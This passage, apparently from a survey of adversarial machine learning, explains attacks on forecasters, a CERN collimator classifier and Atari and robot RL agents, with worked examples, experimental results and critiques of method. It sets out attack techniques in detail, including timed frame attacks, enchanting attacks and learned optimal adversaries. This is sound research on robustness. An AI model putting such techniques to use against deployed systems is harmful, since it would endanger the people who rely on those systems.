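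Tamura and colleagues then tried an attack that changes the timing of the pen's movement. It repeatedly deletes the point that contributes most to the correct answer and inserts a new point midway between two neighbours that contribute little. The sequence stays the same length and the drawn shape changes little, but the pen seems to speed up in one place and slow down in another. These edits, also computed on the convolutional network, cut the LSTM's accuracy on digits to 70.2 per cent. On Chinese characters, its accuracy fell from 96.5 to 53.6 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent under FGSM. Without a comparison with randomly placed edits, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from choosing the right points and how much from any unusual timing.

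### One reading in many windows

A deployed forecaster makes a new prediction at every time step. Its window of readings moves forward by one each time, so each reading appears in several windows. Attacks adapted from images treat each window as a separate input and may change the same reading differently from one window to the next.

Take a forecaster that reads three values and predicts the next one as 0.5 times the first, minus 0.3 times the second, plus 0.8 times the third. The series is 10, 12, 11, 13, 14. Window A contains 10, 12 and 11 and gives a forecast of 10.2, when the true value is 13. Window B contains 12, 11 and 13 and gives 13.1, when the true value is 14. Both forecasts are too low, so FGSM lowers them further. With a budget of 1 per reading, it makes these changes:

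| Reading | FGSM on window A | FGSM on window B | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | not in window | −1 |
| 12 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 11 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 13 | not in window | −1 | −1 |

Perturbing each window separately lowers each forecast by 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.6. The error grows from 2.8 to 4.4 in window A and from 0.9 to 2.5 in window B. But no single record of the series can contain both perturbations, because the second and third readings would have to be 13 and 10 in one window and 11 and 12 in the other.

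Su and colleagues require one change per reading. Their method computes the gradient for every window, adds up the gradients for each reading, and takes the sign of each sum. In the example, the squared error's derivative for the reading 12 is 2 × (−2.8) × (−0.3) = 1.68 in window A and 2 × (−0.9) × 0.5 = −0.90 in window B. The sum is 0.78, so the attacker raises the reading. The same calculation gives the other entries in the last column.

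Window A still gets the full attack. Window B gets the changes +1, −1 and −1, which shift its forecast by 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0, so its error stays at 0.9. The attack increases window A's error at the expense of window B's because window A has the larger error and therefore the larger gradients.

In the experiments of Su and colleagues, a window contained 96 readings, so most readings had to serve 96 forecasts at once. Their full attack repeats the calculation ten times, carries over part of the previous direction as momentum, and limits each change to 10 per cent of the reading. They measured the cost of consistency on road-traffic data with TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster:

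| Attack on TimesNet | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| FGSM, separate changes for each window | 85.9% |
| FGSM, one of the conflicting changes picked at random for each reading | 3.8% |
| Su and colleagues, summed gradients | 15.5% |

Most of FGSM's apparent strength came from changes that nobody could make to a real series. Summing the gradients recovers some of the lost strength, but the attack is still less than a fifth as strong as the inconsistent one. On SegRNN, the only recurrent model attacked, summed gradients raised the error by 4.0 per cent on the traffic data and by 10.6 and 14.8 per cent on two sets of electricity data. Changes picked at random raised it by 0.3, 6.6 and 8.3 per cent. Su and colleagues did not run the inconsistent white-box attack on SegRNN, so it is unknown how much requiring consistency weakens the attack on a recurrent forecaster.

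They also report that their changes transfer better to other models, but on the traffic data the differences are tiny. Changes computed on TimesNet raised the error of the other three forecasters by an average of 0.87 per cent, compared with 0.17 per cent for separate FGSM changes, and they slightly improved SegRNN's forecasts.

Ten steps of FGSM on TimesNet gave the same 85.9 per cent as one. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so the signs of the gradient can hardly have changed between steps. The forecaster's error therefore behaved almost linearly within the budget, unlike DeepSpeech's loss. PGD reached only 59.6 per cent, probably because of its random start. If that start moves a reading in the wrong direction, ten steps of this size cannot take it to the opposite edge of the budget.

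### Acting before the future is known

Summing gradients makes the changes consistent, but it requires future data. The sum for each reading covers every window that contains it and depends on the true values those windows are meant to predict. If the model takes in 96 values and predicts the next 96, the last true value needed comes 191 steps after the reading, or almost eight days later in hourly data. An attacker could therefore use the method to falsify archived data but not a live feed.

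Attacking in real time is harder, even in the small example. When the reading 11 arrives, the attacker can calculate the forecast, 10.2, but does not know that the next value will be 13. Lowering the reading by 1 lowers the forecast to 9.4 and raises the error from 2.8 to 3.6. If the next value had been 9, the same change would have reduced the error from 1.2 to 0.4.

Attacks on agents use the model's own output in place of the correct answer. This does not work with squared error, because the error and its gradient are then both zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow. The attacker can instead push all forecasts up or all of them down. Su and colleagues describe an attack on wind-power forecasts that trains a separate classifier to predict which direction will do more harm.

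In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who sees only a rolling buffer of recent readings and alters the input at no more than about a tenth of the time steps. The victim is a convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. A second model estimates a range for the next value, and the attacker records how wide this range is over time and attacks when it is among the widest tenth of recent ranges. This way of choosing when to attack resembles the timed attacks on game-playing agents.

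The paper's main result, an increase in error of up to 2.42 times, is measured against another attack rather than against clean forecasts. That other attack alters a similar share of time steps, selected without regard to the width of the range. The comparison also counts only the time steps that each attack altered. A wide range means the next value is hard to predict, so the forecasts there would probably have been poor even without an attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues instead write that they attack when the model is confident, although they also explain that the range widens in volatile periods.

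The paper's figures suggest that much of the error at the selected moments was there before the attack. On readings scaled from 0 to 1, FGSM with a budget of 0.05 gave an error of 0.253 at those moments and 0.117 under the comparison attack. Tripling the budget raised the first error by only 0.044 but the second by 0.120. If the attack had caused most of the error at the selected moments, a larger budget should have raised it more. The paper does not report the clean error at the same moments, which would settle the question.

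It is also unclear whether the attack could run on a live feed. The error formula requires the next reading, and the paper does not specify what the attacker uses in its place. The paper also does not specify whether an attack alters only the newest reading or the whole window. Altering the whole window would mean rewriting values that the forecaster has already stored.

### A run of wrong classifications at a particle accelerator

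One wrong prediction in a series may not matter to people who are watching the trend. An attacker then has to cause a run of errors with a single altered signal. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested this at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

Crystal collimators steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber, but they work only when the crystal is within a narrow range of angles. To find the right angle, operators rotate the crystal while one monitor near it and another at the absorber record particle losses. A convolutional network classifies a sliding window of the two signals as "channeling" (the right angle), "partial well" (a weaker effect at a wrong angle) or "no channeling". Because the main concern is noise, the allowed perturbations include disturbances that both monitors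 share and smaller ones in each monitor alone.

The software rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before passing it to the network. Changing one raw reading therefore changes every rescaled value in the window, and the same raw reading usually has a different rescaled value in the next window. An attack on the rescaled values can produce inputs that no raw signal could produce. For example, raising one rescaled value makes the window's mean nonzero.

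Only 9.5 per cent of 296 test windows appeared to withstand a standard PGD attack on the rescaled values, with a simple limit on each value. When Fink and colleagues checked the altered windows against the real preprocessing and the noise limits, the figure was 76.7 per cent. They then ran PGD on the raw signal, with gradients passing through the rescaling, and 79.4 per cent of windows withstood it. Further training on attacked windows raised this to 86.2 per cent and slightly improved accuracy on clean data. With twice the noise, the training raised the share of windows that withstood the attack from 39.2 to 57.8 per cent.

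Fink and colleagues optimised one change to the raw signal against windows 190 to 205 together, to produce a run of errors. The change lowered the network's confidence in "channeling" throughout these windows and changed its predictions to "partial well". An operator could then miss the correct angle and have to repeat the scan, which uses up scarce beam time.

Consistency was probably easier to achieve here than in forecasting. Neighbouring windows differ by only one new reading, and the attacker wants the same wrong answer from all of them. The network also averages its internal features over time before it classifies, so a disturbance can have much the same effect after it moves one place along the window. In the three-value forecaster, by contrast, a reading's weight changes from 0.8 to −0.3 as the window moves. Fink and colleagues demonstrated the run on only one recorded scan, and they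 did not repeat the attack on the network that had received further training.

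## Atari game agents: attacks on every frame and on chosen frames

A forecaster's prediction can be checked against the true value once it arrives, but an agent playing Pong is never given the correct action. It only wins or loses the point, often many steps later. When Huang and colleagues attacked trained Atari agents in 2017, they therefore used the agent's preferred action as FGSM's label, assuming that the agent plays well.

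### The agent's own choice as the label

Using the preferred action as the label works directly for agents that output a probability for each action. A DQN outputs Q-values and always takes the action with the highest one. As a policy, this gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action 0, and a tiny change to the screen almost never alters those probabilities. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the screen. The same problem occurs when a forecast is used as its own correct answer.

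Huang and colleagues got around this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that vary smoothly:

pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ) / (exp(Q₁) + exp(Q₂) + …).

Only the attacker uses these probabilities. The agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose that a state offers three actions with Q = (2.0, 1.9, 0.5). The softmax gives probabilities of 0.470, 0.425 and 0.105. The loss on the first action is −ln 0.470, or 0.755, and its derivative for each Q-value is the probability minus the label, which comes to (−0.530, 0.425, 0.105). Backpropagation carries this on to the pixels:

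∇ₓJ = −0.530·∇ₓQ₁ + 0.425·∇ₓQ₂ + 0.105·∇ₓQ₃.

FGSM therefore mostly lowers Q₁ and raises Q₂. Raising Q₃ counts for only a quarter as much as raising Q₂.

This makes the attack good at changing the agent's action but poor at choosing a harmful one. The easiest switch is to the second action, whose Q-value is only 0.1 below the best, so by the agent's own estimate the mistake loses only 0.1 in future reward. The third action would lose 1.5, but the softmax gives it little weight because its Q-value is low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) describes an alternative, introduced by Pattanaik and colleagues in 2018, that makes the worst action more probable. In the example, the attacker would lower the loss on the third action. The derivatives of that loss with respect to the three Q-values are (0.470, 0.425, −0.895), so raising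 Q₃ would have the largest effect.

### Four games and three training methods

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and with two methods that produce action probabilities. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) runs many copies of the agent in parallel, and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy. For each game and method, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They attacked every time step using FGSM with each of the three norms, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

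In many cases, the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, the DQN agents most of all, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One possible reason is that a DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the example above, a small perturbation that reverses the order of the top two Q-values would change a DQN's action every time, whereas an agent that samples from its action probabilities would choose the second action only slightly more often.

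At the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, as the linear analysis predicts. In one Pong frame, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Unlike faint noise, this changes what the picture shows, much as some word replacements changed the meaning of a movie review.

The ℓ∞ result is hard to turn into a practical attack because, as Huang and colleagues note, a change of 0.001 disappears when the image is rounded to 8 bits. A screen or video signal with 256 brightness levels cannot carry so small a change, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's own software.

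The stack of four frames adds another difficulty, because each frame stays in the agent's input for several decisions and FGSM computes a new change for the whole stack each time. The same frame can receive different changes at successive decisions, as one sensor reading did in overlapping forecasting windows. But someone altering the frames as they arrive could change each one only once.

Later experiments show that undefended agents can fail completely under changes that an 8-bit image can hold without rounding them away. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports attacks with ε = 1/255, which is one brightness level. A standard DQN agent's score fell from 33.9 to 0 in Freeway and from 41,492 to 0 in RoadRunner. Both PGD and an attack called MinBest caused these drops. MinBest, like Huang and colleagues' version of FGSM, makes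 the agent's best action less likely.

### From one agent to another

It was not obvious that changes computed on a substitute agent would also fool the victim. Agents gather their own training data by playing, whereas image classifiers trained for the same task usually learn from the same pictures. Two Pong agents may therefore have seen different situations and learned to rely on different features.

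Huang and colleagues tried substitutes that differed from the victim only in their random starting weights, and substitutes trained with a different algorithm. Changing the starting weights weakened the attack, and changing the algorithm weakened it further, but in most games the return still fell significantly, especially at larger ε. For most combinations of game and algorithm, the ℓ1 attack was almost as effective even when the algorithm differed. The fake ball may explain this, since any agent that can play Pong has to react to something that looks like a ball.

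The substitutes and victims all had the same network architecture, which may have helped the attacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used substitutes with a different architecture, and FGSM then had little effect in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. It lowered a DQN agent's score from 19.83 to 18.38 with a substitute's gradients, compared with −20.31 with the agent's own. In Breakout, the substitute's gradients still lowered the score from 356 to 118, compared with 34 with the agent's own. EDGE, an attack that searches for its changes by optimisation, lowered the Pong score to −9.22 through a substitute, so the failure in Pong was specific to FGSM and similar gradient attacks.

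Korkmaz tested how well a change computed for one state works on others. She computed a direction that easily flips the agent's action in one randomly chosen state, then added the same small change in that direction to every state of another episode. She found the direction with an elastic-net attack, which penalises both the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 size of the change and so concentrates it on fewer pixels. In the table, 0 means no damage and 1 means a score as low as the agent would get by taking its worst action in every state.

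| Game | New direction in every state | One direction from the same game | One direction from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

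In five of the six games, one fixed change did more harm than a separate change made for each state. This is because repeating one mistake can make an agent fail even when it could recover from a series of unrelated ones. In JamesBond, the agent has to jump over obstacles. The fixed change kept pushing it towards the same action, which made its jumps too short, while the separate changes led to a different wrong action each time. In CrazyClimber, the fixed change left the agent stuck in a place where almost any other action would have freed it.

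Transfer between games is less reliable. When Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner method, which penalises only the ℓ2 size of the change, a direction from another game had an impact below 0.04 in three of the six games. Concentrated changes seem to transfer better than diffuse ones, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' results for the ℓ1 attack. Directions computed on ordinary agents also harmed agents trained to resist attacks, with an impact of 1.0 in Pong and 0.397 in RoadRunner.

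### Choosing when to attack

Attacking every frame gives a defender more chances to notice, and it is wasteful because many of an agent's decisions hardly matter. While the ball in Pong is far away, for example, the paddle can move the wrong way and still get back in time. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) formulated the general problem for an attacker who may alter only a limited number of steps. The attacker must choose which steps to alter, and how, to make the agent's return as low as possible. An episode of 1,000 steps allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of choosing the steps alone, so they looked for a simple rule instead.

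Their rule measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s).

The attacker perturbs the frame whenever c reaches a threshold β. For a DQN, the probabilities again come from a softmax over the Q-values. In the state with Q = (2.0, 1.9, 0.5), c is 0.470 − 0.105 = 0.365. With Q = (3, 0, −1), the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and c is about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would leave the first state alone and attack in the second, where even the second-best action lowers expected future reward by 3.

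At each chosen step, Lin and colleagues tried to make the agent take its least preferred action. This avoids a weakness of FGSM, which tends to switch the agent to a harmless second choice. Instead of FGSM, they used the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a small change that produces a particular output, and stopped the search once no pixel differed by more than 0.007, a little under two brightness levels.

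Lin and colleagues tested the timed attack on A3C and DQN agents in MsPacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking a quarter of the time steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. In one Pong example, a small change to the frame just before the ball reached the paddle made the agent move down instead of up and lose the point, while a change when the ball was far away did not affect the reward. DQN agents were again more vulnerable than A3C agents, except in Pong. They suggest that agents that play better may also be more robust, but comparing two algorithms cannot separate the effect of skill from other differences in training.

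The experiment did not compare the chosen quarter with a random quarter, so it does not show how much the rule contributes. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared a different rule with evenly spaced attacks on an A3C agent playing Pong. Kos and Song used FGSM with ε = 0.001 and attacked only when the critic's estimate V(s) was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent is then close to winning a point. These attacks, about 120 per episode, did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, so timing matters, at least in Pong.

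The two rules use different criteria, and each misses some cases. The table shows the result of each rule for four invented states, using the highest Q-value as V.

| Q-values | V | c | Cost of the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.365 | 1.5 |
| 3, 0, −1 | 3 | 0.919 | 4 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, −5 | 3 | 0.250 | 8 |

An attacker who chooses frames by V would waste effort on the third state, where the agent has a high expected return whatever it does. Using c instead would avoid this, but would give a low priority to the fourth state, where one action is disastrous and the other four are equally good. The agent divides its probability among the four good actions, so none of them has a high probability. For a DQN, c also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the Q-values in the first state by ten leaves the decision unchanged but raises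 c from 0.365 to 0.731, so the attacker has to choose a new threshold for each game.

He and colleagues tested the timed attack of Lin and colleagues on six Atari games and four kinds of agent. In all 24 combinations, it did less damage than using FGSM on every frame. The Breakout DQN, for example, scored 58 under the timed attack and 34 under FGSM on every frame. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of finding the critical states. The size of the difference also depends on the threshold for choosing frames, so the result does not rule out that attacking a quarter of the steps can be enough, but it suggests that an attacker cannot count on doing as much damage with fewer frames.

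Kos and Song also reduced the attack's computation without a rule for choosing frames. They computed a new FGSM change only at every tenth frame and kept adding it to the nine frames that followed. This was as damaging as computing a new change for every frame, whereas leaving those nine frames clean made the attack much weaker. As with Korkmaz's fixed directions, keeping up a disturbance mattered more than fitting it to each frame. Kos and Song's agent received one frame of 42 × 42 values at a time, so consecutive inputs shared no frames.

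### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lowering the score is not the only goal an attacker might have. Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" tries to bring the agent to a particular state after H steps, as someone might want to steer a self-driving car into a certain obstacle. It works in a loop:

1. A neural network trained on video of the game predicts the screen that a given sequence of actions would lead to.
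2. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences of H actions and ranks them by how close the predicted final screen is to the target. The best 400 determine where the next round of sampling concentrates. After five rounds, the attacker keeps the best sequence.
3. The Carlini–Wagner method finds a change to the current frame that makes the agent take the first action of that sequence.
4. The game moves on, and the attacker plans again from the state it has actually reached.

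Replanning at every step lets the attacker recover when the agent does not take the intended action or the prediction is wrong. The prediction network needs no information about the agent, but step 3 still requires the agent's gradients.

Lin and colleagues created targets that the agent could reach by saving the game at ten points, playing H random actions from each, and using the resulting screens. For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction network was less accurate. The attack's success thus depends on how predictable the game is and how easily the agent's actions change.

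The success rate should be read with caution because an attack counted as successful if the final screen was within a fixed pixel distance of the target, and Atari screens a few steps apart look very similar. Lin and colleagues did not measure how often an unattacked agent would have ended up equally close. They also chose targets at random rather than for harm, so the experiment measures control over the agent rather than damage to it. Later attackers learned from experience which changes lower the return over a whole episode, instead of planning them explicitly.

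### Noise and retraining

Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise on the same Pong agent. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, while noise of up to 0.05 severely damaged its play. FGSM, tested at 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded at much smaller sizes. For a linear score with equal weights and an input of 42 × 42 values, FGSM would be about 42 times as strong as random signs of the same size, so one would expect a gap of this order from the simple theory.

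They then continued training the agent while adding noise or FGSM changes to every frame. Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM. With enough disturbance during retraining, the agent resisted the attack, even when the FGSM budget was larger or smaller than the one it had trained on. Retraining on FGSM seemed to work better than retraining on noise.

Retraining may not have removed the agent's vulnerability. Kos and Song took one frame, shifted it by varying amounts in the FGSM direction and in a random direction, and mapped the action the agent chose at each point. Before retraining, the map was a patchwork of different actions. Afterwards it was, if anything, more fragmented, so other small changes could still switch the action. Kos and Song warned that slower attacks based on optimisation might succeed where FGSM failed, and later tests confirmed that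 FGSM retraining gives limited protection.

### FGSM beside newer attacks

FGSM is still a common first test. In *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a software tool for testing agents, the example adversarial test applies FGSM at every step to an agent that must drive a car out of a valley. The test maps the positions and speeds at which the attack changes the agent's action. Most of these are near the start and where the car builds momentum to leave the valley. The map helps locate weak spots, but it doesn't distinguish harmless changes of action from those that leave the car stranded.

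RoAd-RL, the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, measures the return instead. It covers two small tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway, where the agent receives 8 or 25 numbers rather than an image. Its design helps explain why PGD harmed the DQN agent in the landing task less than FGSM did. PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 each, so it reaches the edge of the budget only if the gradient's sign stays the same throughout, while FGSM always reaches it in one step. Repeated steps also let an attacker lower the probability of one action more precisely, but the Q-value example shows that this need not reduce the agent's return much.

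An attack that altered only the two most influential numbers at each iteration reduced the soft actor-critic lander's return to 0.802 of normal, doing more damage than FGSM but less than PGD. On the motorway, none of the attacks lowered any agent's average return by more than about 3 per cent, but this does not necessarily mean the agents were robust. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defence, including defences that cut the soft actor-critic driver's return by more than two-thirds. An agent that takes the same action whatever it sees would produce the same result.

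Mohan and colleagues also tested defences that process the observations before the agent receives them. Averaging the last three observations worked best for the lander, raising the soft actor-critic agent's result under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On the motorway, where the attacks had done no harm, the same averaging roughly halved soft actor-critic's return. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered the DQN lander's result under FGSM from about 0.8 to about −2. In these tests the attacker computed gradients for the agent without its defence. An attacker who knew about the averaging could include it in the gradient, so the lander's gain may overstate the protection.

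Of the Atari results, He and colleagues' show most clearly what a test with FGSM alone can miss. The table gives Pong scores for agents with and without adversarial training. AdvRL-GAN and AAT are attackers that learn from the rewards their changes lead to. AAT, He and colleagues' own method, is a Transformer that takes its earlier changes into account. It learns from recorded attacks, a fifth of them made with FGSM.

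| Attack | DQN, ordinary | DQN, adversarially trained | PPO, ordinary | PPO, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.83 | 17.88 | 21.00 | 20.96 |
| FGSM on every frame | −20.31 | 16.08 | −19.56 | 18.86 |
| Timed attack of Lin and colleagues | −17.86 | 15.12 | −14.66 | 20.11 |
| AdvRL-GAN | −12.44 | −3.56 | −20.12 | −5.46 |
| AAT | −20.96 | −10.21 | −19.87 | −7.98 |

FGSM alone brings ordinary agents close to the lowest possible score. It takes only about two points off the scores of agents trained to resist attacks, so testing with FGSM alone would make the defence appear to work. The learned attackers make these same agents lose games they were nearly certain to win. An attack's strength against ordinary agents also does not reliably predict its strength against defended ones. For example, AdvRL-GAN was the weakest of the four attacks on the ordinary DQN but the second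 strongest on the defended one.

The comparison favours FGSM in two ways. He and colleagues describe its changes as visibly noisier than AAT's, so the attacks do not appear to be matched in size. They also write that their FGSM takes several gradient steps, which would make it closer to PGD. These advantages make its failure against the defended agents more telling. In a simulated football game, they found that FGSM and the timed attacks often made the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass to an opponent.

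Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even strong attacks are an inadequate test of defences if they keep every pixel within a budget. In a driving simulator, PGD with a budget of 15/255 covered the camera image with visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were. Some recent defences can remove such noise, even when the budget is large, by using a generative model and the preceding frames to reconstruct the clean image. Sun and colleagues think these defences look strong mainly because the attacks cannot change what an image means.

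The SHIFT attack sets no limit on how much it changes the pixels. It uses a diffusion model, trained on ordinary frames, to generate a realistic image that fits what the agent has already seen but leads it to a worse action. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing, and another makes the car appear to have already passed it. SHIFT cut returns by more than half in several environments and defeated the defences its creators tested.

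This makes SHIFT a different kind of threat from attacks that find errors in a policy. An agent that drives on when its camera shows an empty crossing has read the image correctly, just as a classifier is right to change its label for a review when "bad" is replaced with "fantastic". Training on single images cannot teach the agent to detect pedestrians that the image no longer contains. It would need another sensor or a memory of earlier frames in which they appeared.

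## Learned adversaries: finding the worst sequence of perturbations

The attacks on Atari agents show that scores can collapse, but not how low an attacker could force them within the same perturbation budget. Most of these attacks are myopic, choosing each perturbation for its immediate effect. The worst sequence of perturbations may leave a good decision unchanged because that decision leads the agent to a more dangerous state. To find such a sequence, the attacker has to plan over the whole episode, and reinforcement learning is a natural tool for that.

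### Spoiling a decision or setting a trap

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use small decision trees to prove that myopic attacks can miss the worst case. Here is a simplified version of one, with invented rewards. In the first state, the agent can leave the game with 6 points or go on. If it goes on, it can take 10 points or fall into a trap worth nothing. An agent that plays well goes on and takes the 10 points. Suppose that an attacker can change its choice in both states:

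| Attack | First state | Second state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | goes on | takes 10 points | 10 |
| Myopic: spoil every decision | leaves | not reached | 6 |
| Planned | goes on | falls into the trap | 0 |

The myopic attack makes the agent leave, which keeps it out of the trap. Aiming for the action with the lowest Q-value has the same result. In the first state, going on has a Q-value of 10 and leaving has a Q-value of 6, because Q-values assume that the agent will choose normally from then on. An attacker who intends to interfere again should value going on at 0.

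### What a myopic attack can aim for

MinBest, the objective that Huang and colleagues used, only lowers the probability of the preferred action. Pattanaik and colleagues' attack instead looks for an observation that makes the agent choose an action with a low Q-value. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that its formula used the wrong gradient. If s is the true state and ŝ the altered observation, their corrected attack repeats

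ŝ ← Π(ŝ − η·∇Q(s, π(ŝ))),

where the gradient is taken with respect to ŝ, η is the step size and Π keeps ŝ within the budget. The original formula had Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) instead, as if the false observation were the agent's real situation.

The difference can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose that Q(s, a) = 3s + a and that, near the current state, the policy is π(s) = −s. The corrected quantity is 3s − ŝ, so the attacker raises ŝ. Raising it by 0.1 lowers both the agent's action and the value by 0.1. The original quantity is 3ŝ − ŝ = 2ŝ, so the attacker would lower ŝ. Lowering it by 0.1 raises both the action and the value by 0.1, which helps the agent.

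Even the corrected attack depends on the victim's critic, which may be inaccurate. PPO agents have no Q-network, only a critic that estimates V. An attacker can search for an observation ŝ with a low V(ŝ), but an observation that looks like a bad situation won't necessarily make the agent act badly in its real one. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a critic attack on PPO agents in four simulated robot tasks. In two of them, it did less damage than random noise.

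In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks that do not need the victim's critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack makes the agent's action as different as possible from its normal one. A PPO agent that controls a robot usually draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance matrix Σ. MAD looks for the ŝ that maximises

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)),

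which is twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The Σ⁻¹ measures each change against the agent's usual randomness. If commands to one motor have a standard deviation of 0.1 and commands to another have one of 0.5, a shift of 0.2 contributes 4 for the first motor and only 0.16 for the second.

FGSM cannot start this search because the expression has its minimum, zero, at ŝ = s, so its gradient there is also zero, as it is when a forecast serves as its own correct answer. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the gradient steps so that the search can leave this point. They based the attack on their proof that an agent cannot lose much return if its action distribution changes little, but a large change of action can also be harmless.

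The second attack, Robust Sarsa (RS), trains a new Q-network while the victim acts. Sarsa is a standard learning rule that moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. RS adds a penalty on estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly:

λ·max over â near a of (Q(s, â) − Q(s, a))².

Without the penalty, the attack might aim for an action that looks bad only because of an error in the Q-network. RS applies the corrected formula with this network, so it still needs the gradients of the victim's policy. It is still myopic, because its Q-values estimate the return if the victim acts normally after the current step. In the decision tree, RS would also make the agent leave with 6 points.

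### The attacker's own decision process

Planning requires values that take later attacks into account. Zhang and colleagues showed that such values exist, because attacking a fixed agent is itself a Markov decision process. This is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. From the attacker's side, the parts are as follows:

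- The state is the true state s of the environment.
- The attacker's action is the observation ŝ that it shows the victim, chosen from the permitted set B(s).
- The reward is −r, the negative of the victim's reward.
- The next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a|ŝ)p(s′|s, a). Only the victim's choice depends on ŝ.

The victim has become part of the attacker's environment. The best policy in this process is the worst possible adversary for the victim, and the victim's value under it satisfies

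Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The equation differs from the lowest-Q attack in using Ṽ on the right, the value of the next state under continued attack. In the decision tree, without discounting, the second state is worth min(10, 0) = 0. The first is therefore worth min(0, 6) = 0, and the attacker lets the agent go on. If there are few enough states to list, the attacker can start from any guess for Ṽ and apply the equation repeatedly. With γ below 1, the values converge to the correct Ṽ.

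The proof assumes that the victim no longer learns and that it acts on the current observation alone. When Zhang and colleagues attacked LSTM agents, which also remember earlier observations, they gave the adversary an LSTM too.

### A trap without a neural network

This argument applies even when the victim is not a neural network. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested it on a small grid with a start, a target and several traps. The agent moves one cell at a time. It loses 1 point whenever it enters a trap and gains 1 point when it reaches the target, which ends the game. Its policy is a table of the best move for every cell, which they computed by a standard exact method. Without an attack, the agent walks straight to the target.

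The attacker may report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. Suppose that the agent is directly below a trap and should move right, and that from the cell to its right it should move up. If the attacker reports that the agent is already in that cell, the agent moves up into the trap.

The trained adversary made the agent enter a trap repeatedly and never reach the target. Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted sum. With their discount factor of 0.9, entering a trap at every step would reduce the discounted sum by only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points.

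An even smaller example in the 2020 paper has three states. When the agent is in the first state, the attacker shows it the second, and when it is in the second or third, the attacker shows it the first. The policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under this one. A policy that picks its actions at random still earns some reward, because it ignores the state it is shown.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents have two separate weaknesses. A network can extract the wrong features from an almost unchanged input, as in Pong, and a policy can depend too heavily on exact observations. A smoother network would help only with the first. The grid example shows that an adversary can arrange errors, each too small to matter on its own, so that they matter at every step. It does not show that tiny errors are dangerous, because one cell is a large error on such a small grid. An agent that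 remembers earlier observations can almost cancel the effect of this attack.

### Training the adversary

Robots and video games have too many states for the exact calculation, so Zhang and colleagues train a second neural network as the attacker:

1. The adversary receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The algorithm adds Δ to s and clips the result so that no value differs from the truth by more than ε.
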